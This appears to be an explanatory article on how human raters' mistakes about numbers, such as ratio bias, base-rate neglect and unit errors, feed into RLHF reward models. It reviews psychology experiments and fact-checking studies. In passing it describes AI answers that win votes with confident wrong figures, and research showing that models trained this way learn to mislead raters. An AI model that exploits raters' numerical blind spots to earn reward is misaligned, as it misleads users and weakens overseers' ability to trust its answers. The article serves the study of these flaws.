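# How human raters' errors about numbers corrupt the reward signals used to train AI models

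## From a rater's choice to a training reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its answers. A company pays or invites people, called raters, to compare answers to the same question and pick the better one. Software turns their picks into a reward, and training pushes the model toward answers that earn more of it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces the standard version to 2017 and lists GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat among the models trained with it. The method depends on raters noticing wrong answers, but people often misjudge numbers.

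On Arena (formerly LMArena), a public website, visitors type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. According to Surge AI, which published the vote as part of an attack on the site, one visitor who asked about cake pans chose an answer that treated a 9-inch round pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The losing answer correctly pointed out the difference in volume. The round pan has an area of π × 4.5², or about 64 square inches, while the rectangular pan has an area of 9 × 13 = 117 square inches. At equal depth, the round pan holds about 54% as much batter, so a cook who trusted the winning answer and swapped the rectangular pan for the round one would have almost half the batter left over.

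Surge AI chose this example to make its case, and it has an interest in doing so because it sells expert review of training data, as a commenter noted in *LMArena is a cancer on AI*, a forum thread by jumploops. Its explanation that the wrong answer won because it looked more confident is a guess about one voter's reasoning. Surge AI also reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them, but that figure is for votes in general, not votes about numbers. Another commenter objected that some visitors deliberately ask about subjects they know well, where they can easily spot mistakes. The pan vote is therefore evidence that an answer with a plain numerical error can win a comparison, but not of how often this happens.

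Arena votes are used mainly for a leaderboard, but they can also be used for training. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) built a reward from Arena votes and trained a language model on it.

### The pipeline, step by step

RLHF usually starts with a model already trained on a large body of text and then on example answers written by people. Engineers give the model a prompt, such as the pan question, and sample two answers, A and B. A rater reads both and chooses one.

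Interfaces often let the rater grade the strength of the choice. Lambert's chapter *Preference Data*, from a textbook on RLHF, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that forces a choice. Developers usually discard the grading and keep only a binary record of which answer won, called the preference label. The label doesn't record the rater's reasons, so "A over B" looks the same whether the rater worked out the areas, liked the layout or guessed. It also doesn't show that A is correct. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often just the better of the two, and both may be wrong.

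A large set of such labels goes into training a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. The usual bridge between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into a scale. Singh, Nan and colleagues note that Arena uses the same model to turn its votes into rankings. It reads:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

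Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it.

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the correct pan answer a score of 1.2 and the wrong one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, exp(−0.8) is about 0.45, and the formula predicts that raters will prefer the correct answer 1/1.45 = 69% of the time. The usual training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's actual choice. If the rater picked the correct answer, the penalty is −ln(0.69) = 0.37. If the rater picked the wrong one, it is −ln(0.31) = 1.17. The Arena voter picked the wrong one, so the training step reduces the penalty by lowering the score of the correct answer and raising the score of the wrong one. The calculation uses only the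 scores and the rater's choice, not the pans' areas. One label among many thousands barely moves the scores, but a mistake that many raters share can move them a lot.

In the last step, the reward model replaces the raters. The model in training, which researchers call the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its average score. The most common algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), according to *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025). Developers normally subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from the model it started as, which limits how far training can change it to raise the score. They also tend to repeat the cycle with fresh labels on the newer policy's answers; Meta collected its data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. Within a cycle, though, the reward model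 alone scores the policy's new answers, so whatever it learned about numbers from the labels, right or wrong, affects the scores of answers that no rater has read.

### Three things called "reward"

Wen and colleagues separate three quantities that the word "reward" tends to blur.

True correctness is what the developer wants. The winning pan answer is wrong, so it earns 0 on this measure. The rater's judgement is a person's assessment of the answer, usually made in limited time and with the usual human shortcuts. In this case, the Arena voter preferred the wrong answer. The learned proxy is the reward model's score, which approximates the rater's judgement because asking a person about every answer during training would cost far too much. Training raises the learned proxy directly. True correctness rises with it when raters judge well, but may not change at all when they judge badly.

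Wen and colleagues measured these gaps in a programming task. In a pilot study, their student evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complex inputs such as large integers. The team therefore built a stand-in for the students, which counted a program as good if it passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. The stand-in's verdicts correlated with the students' at 0.59, almost as closely as the students' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). True correctness correlated with the students' verdicts at only 0.49. The task was code, not numerical claims in prose, and the researchers wrote the stand-in by hand instead of training it on labels. But the difficulty carries over, because even a perfect copy of the raters would still skip large integers as they did.

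Developers commonly test a reward model by measuring how often it predicts which answer raters preferred, but this does little to catch raters' errors about numbers. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, calls this measure of accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". If the test labels come from raters with the same weaknesses as those who labeled the training data, the test counts their mistakes as correct answers, and a model that reproduces them scores well.

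### Kinds of error and kinds of number

A false positive is a wrong answer that a rater accepts as correct, and a false negative is a correct answer that a rater rejects as wrong. The pan vote looks like both at once, but the voter was choosing between two answers, not judging whether each was correct. The voter may have missed the error, noticed it but preferred the answer anyway, or not cared. A commenter in jumploops's thread pointed out that Arena asks visitors which answer best fits their needs, which may not include accuracy. Studies in which raters judge whether an answer is correct therefore measure missed errors directly, while preference labels give only indirect evidence of them.

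The effect of rater errors also depends on whether they follow a pattern. Random errors are equally likely on any two answers that are equally right or wrong, whatever their other features. A tired rater who clicks the wrong button makes random errors. Systematic errors depend on a feature of the answer, such as a precise-looking figure that makes raters trust a false claim. Because systematic errors recur, a reward model can learn them.

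Majority voting corrects raters' random errors but not the errors they share. If each rater is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of 11 raters is right about 92% of the time. This supports one commenter's argument in the thread that voters need no expertise so long as each is right more than half the time. But if a claim fools 70% of people, a majority of 11 raters gets it wrong about 92% of the time, and hiring more raters makes a wrong majority more likely. Casper and colleagues warn that mistakes can be correlated across raters, and they list cognitive biases and common misconceptions among the things that lower label quality. Below, "numerical blind spot" means a kind of numerical, statistical or unit error that raters regularly miss.

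Numerical claims come in five kinds, which call for different checks:

| Kind of claim | A wrong example | The correct version |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 17 × 24 = 398 | 17 × 24 = 408 |
| Magnitude | A billion seconds is about three years | It is about 32 years |
| Ratio and percentage | A price that falls 20% and then rises 20% is back where it began | It ends at 96% of the starting price |
| Statistical inference | A test is 95% accurate, so a positive result means a 95% chance of disease | If 1 person in 1,000 has the disease, the chance is about 2% |
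| Units | 500 micrograms is 5 milligrams | It is 0.5 milligrams |

A calculator is enough to check the first row, but it doesn't help a rater who doesn't see that the fourth row needs a base rate. Real claims often fit more than one row. The pan answer is basically a ratio claim, since it implies that two areas are equal when their ratio is about 1 to 1.8, but a rater needs some geometry and arithmetic to find that out.

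### Who or what supplies the feedback in 2026

Human preference labels are now one of several sources of reward. A developer can also use an AI judge, a language model that grades or compares answers in place of a rater. Another option is a verifiable reward, which a program computes without any human judgement of the individual answer, for example by comparing the last line of a maths solution with an answer key or by running tests on code. According to Lambert, it is unknown how much of the preference data for the latest models comes from humans and how much from AI.

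AI developers still use human labels. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that workers from data platforms help improve Anthropic's models through "preference selection", among other tasks. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model lists preference data from reinforcement learning, and adds that feedback from users' thumbs buttons may go into training. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data in the post-training mix, and Google lists the same for Gemma 4. OpenAI's disclosures are vaguer. Its documentation for GPT-5.6 mentions information from users, "human trainers" and researchers. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes vendors and experienced professionals who create data, but doesn't mention preference labels.

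AI judges have spread partly because human data is expensive and awkward to buy. Lambert reports that many new teams skip it and use AI feedback or somebody else's reward model. For open-ended questions, developers increasingly give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. *C2* (2026) reports that most rubric methods take their rubrics from human annotators or proprietary models and largely assume they are correct. So a person's numerical mistake in a rubric can still affect the reward, even when no person compares the answers.

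Developers mostly use verifiable rewards where a right answer exists in advance, as it does in much of mathematics and code. Answer keys can also produce preference labels without a rater, because a developer can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one and mark the correct one as the winner. Lambert describes human preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer, as when choosing the better of two poems. But raters still judge some numbers that do have right answers. The pan question has one, but nobody had written it into an answer key before the visitor asked. The same is true of a percentage in the middle of a business plan or a dose in a paragraph of health advice. Raters are most likely to judge numbers like these, because they appear in answers that developers evaluate as a whole.

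Companies mostly keep private how carefully they check preference labels. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness, including where their human-made data comes from, what instructions the people who make it receive, and how companies pay and protect those people. The average total was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, and training data was among the most opaque topics. European law now requires a public summary of training content for general-purpose models, with enforcement from August 2026. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running assessment of these summaries, found 80 of them and listed another 46 models that appeared to need one but had none. AIAL grades each summary from A+ to F, and gave GPT-6 Astra's a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5's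 a C and a D+. Neither company explains in its summary how it collects preference labels or checks them for mistakes.

Openly released models are not much better on this point. As of 2026, Lambert knows of none that comes with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it, though the HelpSteer datasets from the chipmaker NVIDIA come closest. A modest contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000 and runs for about six weeks. The buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions for the raters, which people outside the lab normally don't see. One exception is the instructions OpenAI released in 2022 for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model. OpenAI later deleted them, but Lambert recovered a copy and hosts it. For most current models, outsiders cannot find out whether the raters had a calculator, how long they had for each answer, or whether anyone told them to check the figures.

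## How people misjudge magnitudes, ratios, statistics and units

Psychologists have studied errors about numbers for decades, mostly by asking volunteers to choose between bets, rate risks or mark numbers on a line. The volunteers were mainly students and survey panel members, and they were not judging AI answers. The experiments are still useful because the experimenter knows the right answer and can change one feature of a number at a time. The results show how often people err and in which direction, and therefore whether an error is systematic enough for a reward model to learn.

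### Ratios

Psychologists call people's attraction to a larger count, even at worse odds, the ratio bias. In *Conflict Between Intuitive and Rational Processing* (Denes-Raj and Epstein, 1994), participants won a dollar each time they drew a red jelly bean, and they chose which of two bowls to draw from. The small bowl held 1 red bean out of 10, and in one version the large bowl held 7 out of 100. The small bowl gave better odds, 10% against 7%, but 40% of participants chose the large one. With 9 red beans in the large bowl, 61% chose it, according to *Innumeracy and incentives* (Dale, Rudski and colleagues, 2007). Later accounts differ slightly on the version with 8 red beans. *Factors influencing the ratio bias* (Bourdin and Vetschera, 2018) reports that nearly half chose the large bowl, while *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times* (Alós-Ferrer, Garagnani and Hügelschäfer,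 2016) reports that a majority did.

People sometimes make this mistake knowingly. *Graphical Depiction of Statistical Information Improves Gambling-Related Judgments* mentions participants who said they knew the small bowl was better and chose the large one anyway. The mistake also lost them little money, since taking a 7% chance of a dollar over a 10% chance costs three cents a draw on average.

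In the original design, the small bowl was always the better choice, so someone who chose at random would have picked the large bowl half the time and looked biased. Dale and colleagues therefore made the large urn the better choice in half of their rounds. Each student made 300 choices on a computer that displayed the number of marbles in both urns. They chose correctly 59% of the time when the small urn was better and 75.5% of the time when the large one was. The bias is real, but it accounts for a gap of about 16 points, and students also made many errors unrelated to it. Paying ten cents per red marble did not reduce the bias, though it improved accuracy among students who played half of the session for money and half for nothing. Practice reduced the bias a little but did not change overall accuracy.

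Bourdin and Vetschera got similar results with 136 business students in Vienna, who could also declare two bets equal. The students chose the worse bet 31% of the time when the better one had small numbers, and 21% of the time when the better one had large numbers. The researchers had asked them to answer intuitively, without calculators, so the results describe first impressions.

Other researchers doubt that the bias matters much outside the laboratory. Lefèbvre, Vieider and Villeval (2009), in *The Ratio Bias Phenomenon*, found that it disappeared once they excluded order effects and offered substantial rewards. Bourdin and Vetschera describe replications by Passerini and colleagues in which the bias became rare or vanished after small edits to the instructions, such as removing one sentence. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues gave 149 students in Cologne a written question asking them to choose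 between 8 in 100 and 1 in 10, with a small payment for a correct answer, and only 14 got it wrong. The students typically took about 42 seconds, and the effect of ratio bias on raters probably depends on how long they spend on the numbers.

Psychologists use the term denominator neglect for the error of comparing counts while overlooking the totals. *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* (Garcia-Retamero, Okan and Cokely, 2012) reviews an experiment with national samples of 513 Americans and 534 Germans. Participants read about an invented drug, Estatin. Of 800 patients who did not take it, 80 died of a heart attack, compared with 5 of the 100 who did. The drug halves the risk, from 10% to 5%, but a reader who compares 5 deaths with 80 will conclude that it prevents 94% of them. Among participants with low numeracy (the ability to understand and use numbers, proportions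 and probabilities), 71% overestimated the benefit, compared with 25% of those with high numeracy.

The researchers then swapped the group sizes, so that 40 of 800 treated patients and 10 of 100 untreated patients died. The drug still halved the risk, but the treated group had more deaths. This time, 67% of the low-numeracy group and 19% of the high-numeracy group underestimated the benefit.

The 71% includes many people who would have been wrong anyway. The researchers counted an estimate as accurate only if it was exactly right, and 56% of low-numeracy participants missed even when the groups were equal and their sizes could not mislead anyone. The unequal groups mainly determined the direction of the error, which a reward model could learn. A true report of a drug trial can make the drug look far better or far worse depending on which group was larger.

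In a similar experiment, 96 Polish immigrants to Britain showed more denominator neglect when the information was in English than when it was in Polish. Raters who work in a second language may also be more prone to this error.

People can judge the smaller of two risks to be the larger when it is stated with bigger numbers. In an experiment by Yamagishi that Garcia-Retamero and colleagues describe, participants rated a cancer that kills 1,286 people in 10,000 (about 13%) as riskier than one that kills 24.14 in 100 (about 24%).

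A table with two groups and two outcomes sets a similar trap. Suppose that 80 treated patients recover and 20 don't, while 40 untreated patients recover and 10 don't. The correct comparison subtracts one recovery rate from the other:

80 / (80 + 20) − 40 / (40 + 10) = 0.8 − 0.8 = 0

The treatment had no effect. But *The effects of numeracy and presentation format on judgments of contingency* (Cooper and Vallée-Tourangeau, 2020) reviews research finding that people give the most weight to the cell where the treatment and the good outcome coincide, here the 80, and the least to the cell where neither occurs. Some people use all four numbers, comparing the total number of cases that fit the claim (80 + 10 = 90) with the total that don't (20 + 40 = 60), but this still wrongly suggests that the treatment works.

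People also judge the same risk differently depending on how it is written. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2021) showed British adults risks of death in a survey of 2,500 people. They asked them to rate each risk on a slider from "very low risk" to "very high risk", which had no visible numbers but was scored from 0 to 100. For risks between 1% and 20%, people who saw "x in 100" gave ratings about 10 points higher than people who saw a percentage. The difference from percentages was about 13 points for "x in 1000" and about 30 for "1 in x".

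Freeman and colleagues gave another group the percentages with an 11-point scale to check whether people who saw "12%" had simply moved the slider 12% of the way. The ratings differed significantly only for the 20% risk. *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates* reports the effect outside medicine. Of the participants who read about a rise in immigration as a percentage, 54.1% called it high or very high, compared with 76.5% of those who read about the same rise as "1 in X".

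One small experiment, *Maximizers' Susceptibility to the Effect of Frequency vs. Percentage Format*, found the opposite. Participants rated risks higher when they were given as percentages than as frequencies (3.26 against 2.66). The paper reports a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, but its test statistic, F(1, 113) = 3.54, corresponds to about 0.06. The larger experiments deserve more weight.

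These results suggest that a rater comparing two accurate answers could prefer one because of how its number is written. They don't show that anybody would accept a false figure, since there is no correct place on a slider for a 5% risk. Context can also outweigh the number. In another of Freeman and colleagues' experiments, people judged a 0.1% risk for an 85-year-old man with a heart condition and diabetes to be higher than a 20% risk for a healthy 30-year-old man. They may have been right to distrust such odd figures, but this means they may miss a wrong number that fits the story.

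### Large numbers and compound growth

On a line from one thousand to one billion, one million belongs about 0.1% of the way along. Landy, Silbert and Goldin (*Estimating Large Numbers*, 2013) asked American adults to place numbers on such lines. About half spaced the numbers correctly. Nearly all the others put one million close to the middle, as though thousand, million and billion were evenly spaced. The middle is about 500 million, so they were off by a factor of about 500. The people who made this error also tended to be more optimistic about political measures that would achieve very little, judging by the numbers in the measures' descriptions.

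Size alone may not make large numbers difficult. Kreis, Groß and Pachur (2024), in *Real-world estimation taps into basic numeric abilities*, gave some participants a line from 0 to 1,000 and others a line from 0 to 100 million, with every number multiplied by 100,000. People took about the same time per number, 4.3 and 4.4 seconds. Those who placed numbers more accurately were also somewhat better at estimating the populations of countries, and the strength of this link did not depend on which line they had seen. This is consistent with the earlier study by Landy and colleagues, where the errors came from treating the names of numbers as evenly spaced. Multiplying every number by 100,000 doesn't change its position on the line, so a participant can ignore the extra zeros.

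Background knowledge may give a rater little help in judging a population figure. When participants estimated populations in Kreis and colleagues' first experiment, the typical participant's typical error was 0.36 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 2.3 too high or too low. If an AI answer gives twice a country's actual population, many readers won't find it any less plausible than their own guess.

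People also give the first digit of a number too much weight. In *Left digit bias in children's and adults' paper-and-pencil number line estimation*, Barth, Rutkowski and colleagues (2025) asked people to mark numbers on lines, on paper and on a computer. Participants placed numbers like 698 too far to the left of numbers like 701, although the two should almost touch. Adults showed a strong bias in both formats. Barth and colleagues cite many replications, along with an earlier paper-and-pencil test in which one group of adults showed the bias and another didn't. They also cite related effects on prices ($2.99 seems much cheaper than $3.00) and on medical professionals' decisions about whether a patient's age rules out heart surgery. This is probably a minor problem for checking AI answers, because the bias can't hide a large error, though it could tip a comparison between 1.99 million and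 2.01 million.

People can miss enormous errors when a calculation involves compound growth. Surge AI, which also gave the pan example, describes another Arena vote in which a visitor asked how to turn $1,200 into $12 billion in five years. The winning answer called this "a thrilling challenge" and gave a roadmap, sample portfolios and a growth table that ended at $12 billion. The losing answer pointed out that the plan needed a 10-million-fold return.

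The yearly growth is the fifth root of 10 million, or about 25. The money would have to go like this:

| End of year | Amount needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | $1,200 |
| 1 | $30,000 |
| 2 | $757,000 |
| 3 | $19 million |
| 4 | $478 million |
| 5 | $12 billion |

A reader who looked only at the first step would see a goal of $30,000, which is wildly ambitious but sounds like an amount of money people have. About 96% of the gain comes in the last year. At a steady 10% a year, $1,200 would grow to about $1,930 in five years and would take 169 years to reach $12 billion.

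The losing answer and Surge AI's criticism of the voters are also imprecise about numbers. The losing answer called the goal "mathematically impossible", but 25-fold growth every year is mathematically possible, though hopeless as an investment plan. Surge AI mocks the voters for choosing a model that promised "a trillion dollars", which is 83 times the amount in question. This may be a joke, but a reader could easily miss it.

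Experiments on compound growth go back at least to 1975, when Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people the first few values of a rapidly growing series and asked them to continue it. People grossly underestimated the later values. A rater who makes this error may reject a correct figure for the cost of a long loan because it looks too high, or accept the $12 billion plan because they don't see how extreme a growth rate it requires.

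### Base rates, p-values and confidence intervals

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues gave students in Cologne three problems that require a base rate, meaning how common something is before considering any test result or witness. In the hardest problem, one person in 10,000 has a genetic disorder. A test detects 99% of cases and gives a false positive for 1% of healthy people. Jonathan tests positive, and the students had to say whether the chance that he has the disorder is above or below 50%.

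In a population of a million, about 100 people have the disorder, and 99 of them test positive. So do 1% of the 999,900 people without it, or 9,999 people. Jonathan is therefore one of 10,098 people who test positive, of whom 99 have the disorder, so his chance of having it is about 1%. Of 144 students, 122 (85%) wrongly answered that his chance was above 50%, while answering by coin flip would be wrong about half the time.

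The other two problems were easier. In one, a witness who is right 80% of the time says that a cab was blue, in a city where 15% of cabs are blue. The chance that it was blue is 41%, but 62% of students put it above half. In the other, a camera scans a city with 10 criminals and 10,000 innocent people, and sounds the alarm for 70% of criminals and 30% of innocents. About 40% of students thought that an alarm probably meant a criminal. The true probability is 7 in 3,007, or 0.23%. The published article gives it as "~23%", which is a hundred times too high, presumably because somebody dropped the "0."

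The same students answered the urn question, in the same session and for the same pay, and only 9% got it wrong. If 11 such students answered independently, the majority would be wrong about once in 5,000 times on the urn question and 99.7% of the time on the genetic test. Neglect of the base rate therefore looks like an error that most of these students share, while ratio bias in a carefully worded question looks like an occasional mistake.

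The extent of base-rate neglect is disputed. Bourdin and Vetschera note that it depends strongly on format, and that people reason differently with "4 out of 10" than with "40%". On that view, people can use base rates when the problem is stated as counts of people, as in the imaginary million above. An AI answer that quotes a test's accuracy as a percentage doesn't give them that help.

Medical training does not reliably prevent errors about probability. In 1978 Casscells and colleagues asked 60 doctors and students at Harvard's teaching hospitals how likely it is that someone who tests positive for a disease has it, if the disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and the test has a 5% false positive rate. Only 11 gave the right answer, about 2%, and the most common answer was 95%. When Manrai and colleagues repeated the question in Boston more than three decades later, 14 of 61 people got it right,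 and the most common answer was still 95%.

Researchers who use statistics in their work also misread them. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. People often misread it as the probability that there is no effect. In 2002, Haller and Krauss asked people in German psychology departments to judge six statements about a significant result, all of which were false. All of the students accepted at least one statement, as did about 90% of the researchers and 80% of the people who taught statistics.

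People also misinterpret confidence intervals. If a study were repeated many times, about 95% of its 95% confidence intervals would contain the true value. It doesn't follow that any particular reported interval has a 95% chance of containing it. In 2014, Hoekstra and colleagues tested 120 researchers and 442 students with six statements that the team considered false. Both groups accepted more than three on average, and the researchers did barely better than the students. Miller and Ulrich later objected that some of the statements are defensible on a reasonable reading, so how badly the participants did is debatable.

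These last errors make it harder to fix preference labels by hiring experts. A psychologist rating an AI's explanations of a p-value may well prefer a wrong definition that sounds clear to the correct one, which sounds evasive.

### Units

Expressing a quantity in a different unit changes the number, and people respond to the number. According to Bourdin and Vetschera, Bonner and Newell found in 2008 that cancer seems riskier to people who read that it kills 36,500 people a year than to people who read that it kills 100 a day, which is the same rate.

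Pandelaere and colleagues found a similar effect with products in 2011. The difference between a seven-year and a nine-year warranty seems larger when they are written as 84 and 108 months, though the increase is 29% either way. They also found that more people switched to a healthier snack when labels gave the energy in kilojoules, a smaller unit than kilocalories that gives bigger numbers.

Some units mislead people even when nobody changes them. American drivers measure fuel economy in miles per gallon, and Larrick and Soll showed in 2008 that people wrongly treat equal gains in miles per gallon as equal savings of fuel. Over 10,000 miles, replacing a car that does 10 miles per gallon with one that does 20 saves 500 gallons. Going from 25 to 50 saves only 200, although the gain in miles per gallon is more than twice as big. A rater with a calculator could make this mistake as easily as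 one without, because the mistake is subtracting miles per gallon instead of gallons used.

Mistakes with units can do physical harm. In 2014 Yin and colleagues studied 287 parents giving their children liquid medicine, and about four in ten measured a different dose from the one they intended. Among parents who thought in teaspoons or tablespoons, 42.5% made this error, compared with 27.6% of those who used only millilitres. The researchers did not assign the units at random, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the parents. The units themselves could also contribute, because a tablespoon holds three times as much as a teaspoon and kitchen spoons vary in size.

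None of these experiments asked people to spot a wrong unit in a text, which is what a rater would have to do. This is probably hard, because a sentence with such an error can read normally. If an answer converts 500 micrograms to 5 milligrams instead of 0.5, both units are familiar and the only sign of the error is the position of the decimal point.

### Why people trust figures they haven't checked

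The errors described so far come from people who were thinking about the number. Often readers don't think about it and instead take its presence as a sign of quality.

Jerez-Fernández and colleagues reported in 2014 that people judge someone who gives a precise estimate to be more confident than someone who gives a round one. This is sensible in ordinary conversation, where a friend who says that the train leaves at 7:43 has probably looked it up, while one who says "about a quarter to eight" may not have. Zhang and Schwarz found in 2012 that readers also expect an estimate to be more accurate when it uses finer units, such as 365 days instead of one year, and that the effect depends on whether they consider the source trustworthy and informed.

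The inference fails when the writer can be precise without effort. A language model can produce "$11,987,400" as easily as "about $12 million", whether or not it has calculated anything. According to Surge AI, the answer with the $12 billion plan also contained invented financial figures for half a dozen real Indian companies. In another vote it describes, the winning answer quoted salary figures and rankings for the five best companies to work for, and the rankings were false. These are selected examples, and both answers were also heavily formatted, so we can't tell from the votes whether the figures persuaded the voters.

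Eriksson came closer to isolating the effect in 2012, using mathematics instead of precise figures. He asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of two research abstracts. He had added a sentence with an equation unrelated to the study to one of them, chosen at random. Among people with degrees in the humanities or social sciences, 62% rated the abstract with the equation higher. Among those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology, who could read the equation, 46% did, which shows no preference for it.

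A related finding did not replicate. Tal and Wansink had reported that adding a trivial chart to a text about a drug made readers much more likely to believe the drug worked. Dragicevic and Jansen (2018) tried four times to reproduce this with people recruited through crowdsourcing sites, and found that the text with the chart was no more persuasive than the text alone, and sometimes less. If anything, the chart helped people understand the figures a little. So looking scientific doesn't make a text persuasive to everyone. Eriksson's result comes from a single experiment, and the safest reading is that decoration works best on people who can't check it.

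### From volunteers to paid raters

The OECD's most recent Survey of Adult Skills is a starting point for estimating a typical rater's numeracy. It tested people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies in 2022 and 2023. On average, 25% of adults in OECD countries scored at Level 1 or below in numeracy. At that level, people can do simple sums with whole numbers or money but struggle with problems that take several steps. Only 14% reached the top two levels. In the United States, 34% were at Level 1 or below.

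Companies could screen raters with a simple test, which would exclude most of the people in that bottom quarter. This should greatly reduce errors like the one about Estatin, where high-numeracy participants did nearly three times as well, but it would not eliminate them. A quarter of the high-numeracy participants still overestimated the drug's benefit. Numeracy also seems to give no protection against some effects. In one of Freeman and colleagues' experiments, more numerate people were as affected as others by the difference between "10 in 1000" and "1%".

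Pay doesn't reliably remove the ratio bias. It disappeared when Lefèbvre and colleagues offered substantial rewards, but it persisted when Dale and colleagues made small payments, and among the Vienna students even though the five highest scorers won 50-euro vouchers. A rater who judges an answer every few seconds is probably more like the Vienna students, who relied on intuition, than the Cologne students, who took longer over the urns and rarely chose wrongly. But the Cologne students also spent about half a minute on the genetic test question, with money at stake, and most got it wrong. More time would not have helped them, because they lacked a method for solving it.

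The error rates in these studies don't apply directly to raters. Psychologists designed many of the problems to induce mistakes, so an 85% error rate on one of them doesn't measure how many ordinary statistical claims a rater would get wrong. Raters may also have calculators and search engines, which most of the participants lacked. A rater who compares two answers often has a hint that the participants didn't, because one answer may contradict the other. In the votes on the cake pans and the $12 billion, the voter chose an answer even though the other one explained exactly what was wrong with it. But Surge AI picked those votes because they were bad, so its list would have excluded votes in which the hint worked.

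The laboratory tasks were easier than rating in one respect, because every participant knew which number the question was about. A rater reading a long business plan or a page of health advice first has to notice that a figure needs checking.

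## How often raters miss wrong numbers in text and calculations

The most direct measure of how well people notice wrong numbers is recall, the share of errors that they find. To measure it, researchers need a text whose errors they already know, because they either planted them or checked every figure. Many studies instead report agreement, which is how often several people gave the same verdict. Agreement is easier to measure, but it can be high even when everyone missed the same mistake. Some studies also group wrong numbers with wrong names and other factual errors, so their results are only a rough guide to how often people miss wrong numbers.

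### Wrong numbers in sports stories

In *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, Thomson and Reiter (2020) had crowd workers fact-check 21 basketball stories that three AI systems had written from game statistics. The workers marked 418 errors, about 20 per story, and 184 of them were wrong numbers. The stories averaged 289 words, so there was about one wrong number every 33 words.

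Workers marked each wrong word or number, assigned it to one of six categories and supplied a correction. In one sample passage, the Memphis Grizzlies outscore the Phoenix Suns 59–42 in the first half, but the real score was 46–52. To catch the error, a worker has to look up the game and add the scores of the first two quarters. The researchers paid $8 per story, or roughly $20 an hour if a story takes 25 minutes.

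After trouble with careless workers, the researchers also accepted only highly rated ones with American degrees. Each candidate rechecked a story whose errors the researchers already knew, and had to find at least 70% of them. Of the 18 people who attempted this test, ten made no effort, four tried and failed, and four passed. Half of those who tried missed more than 30% of the known errors, though the test covered errors of every kind, not just wrong numbers. Three of those who passed went on to check all 21 stories, and all three regularly played or watched basketball.

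An error normally made the final list only if at least two of the three workers marked it. All three agreed on 124 of the 184 wrong numbers, or 67%. In another 42 cases, one worker left the number unmarked, and in the other 18, one worker marked it but put it in a different category. Thomson and Reiter looked at errors of all kinds that one worker had left unmarked, and concluded that in most cases the worker had missed a real error.

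These counts give a rough estimate of recall. Suppose that each worker notices each wrong number with the same probability p, independently of the others. Among the numbers that at least two workers noticed, the share that exactly two noticed is then

3(1 − p) / (3 − 2p)

Setting this equal to 42/184 gives a p of about 0.91. Under this assumption, each worker found about 91% of the wrong numbers, and the list is missing only about four.

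The assumption is generous, because everyone tends to miss the numbers that are hard to check. If the stories contained 60 more wrong numbers that all three workers overlooked, agreement would still be 67%, but the workers would have found only 184 of 244, or 75%. Thomson and Reiter partly guarded against such shared misses by annotating the stories themselves, and their annotations were similar to the workers'. They don't estimate how many errors both groups missed.

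*Generation Challenges* (Thomson and Reiter, 2021) reports a later competition in which teams looked for errors in 30 more stories and were scored against a list made in the same way. A team from Laval University used software to highlight suspicious passages, then had one person check the text. This person found 86% of the wrong numbers on the list, 92% of the wrong names and 68% of the wrong words. The software alone flagged 44% of the wrong numbers. Even with the software's help, the checker missed about one in seven of the wrong numbers on the list, and that doesn't count any that the three workers had missed when they made it.

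Ordinary raters probably do worse than the basketball workers, who had passed a test, knew the sport, could look up the official statistics and had no other job than finding errors. The stories also had so many mistakes that a worker would expect one in nearly every sentence. A rater who reads a current model's answer may see dozens of correct figures before a wrong one, and so has less reason to keep checking.

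### Checking a calculation and doing one

People seem to check calculations very well when they are asked to judge one short step at a time. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIG-Bench Mistake, a dataset of solutions written by Google's PaLM 2 model. It includes 300 solutions to arithmetic problems, with an average of five steps. At least three people without special expertise checked each solution, marking each step as right or wrong and stopping at the first wrong one, and the majority decided. Their agreement on the arithmetic problems, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.984, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

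The researchers present this as evidence that people can identify such mistakes without expertise, but they didn't compare the marks with an independent list of the mistakes. Their counts suggest that the annotators missed a few. Of the 300 solutions, 255 had a wrong final answer, but the annotators found a mistake in only 238, so at least 17 of the 255 (7%) had no step marked as wrong. Some of the 17 may have had correct answers in an unexpected format, because the researchers counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly. In the rest, most of the annotators must have accepted a faulty step.

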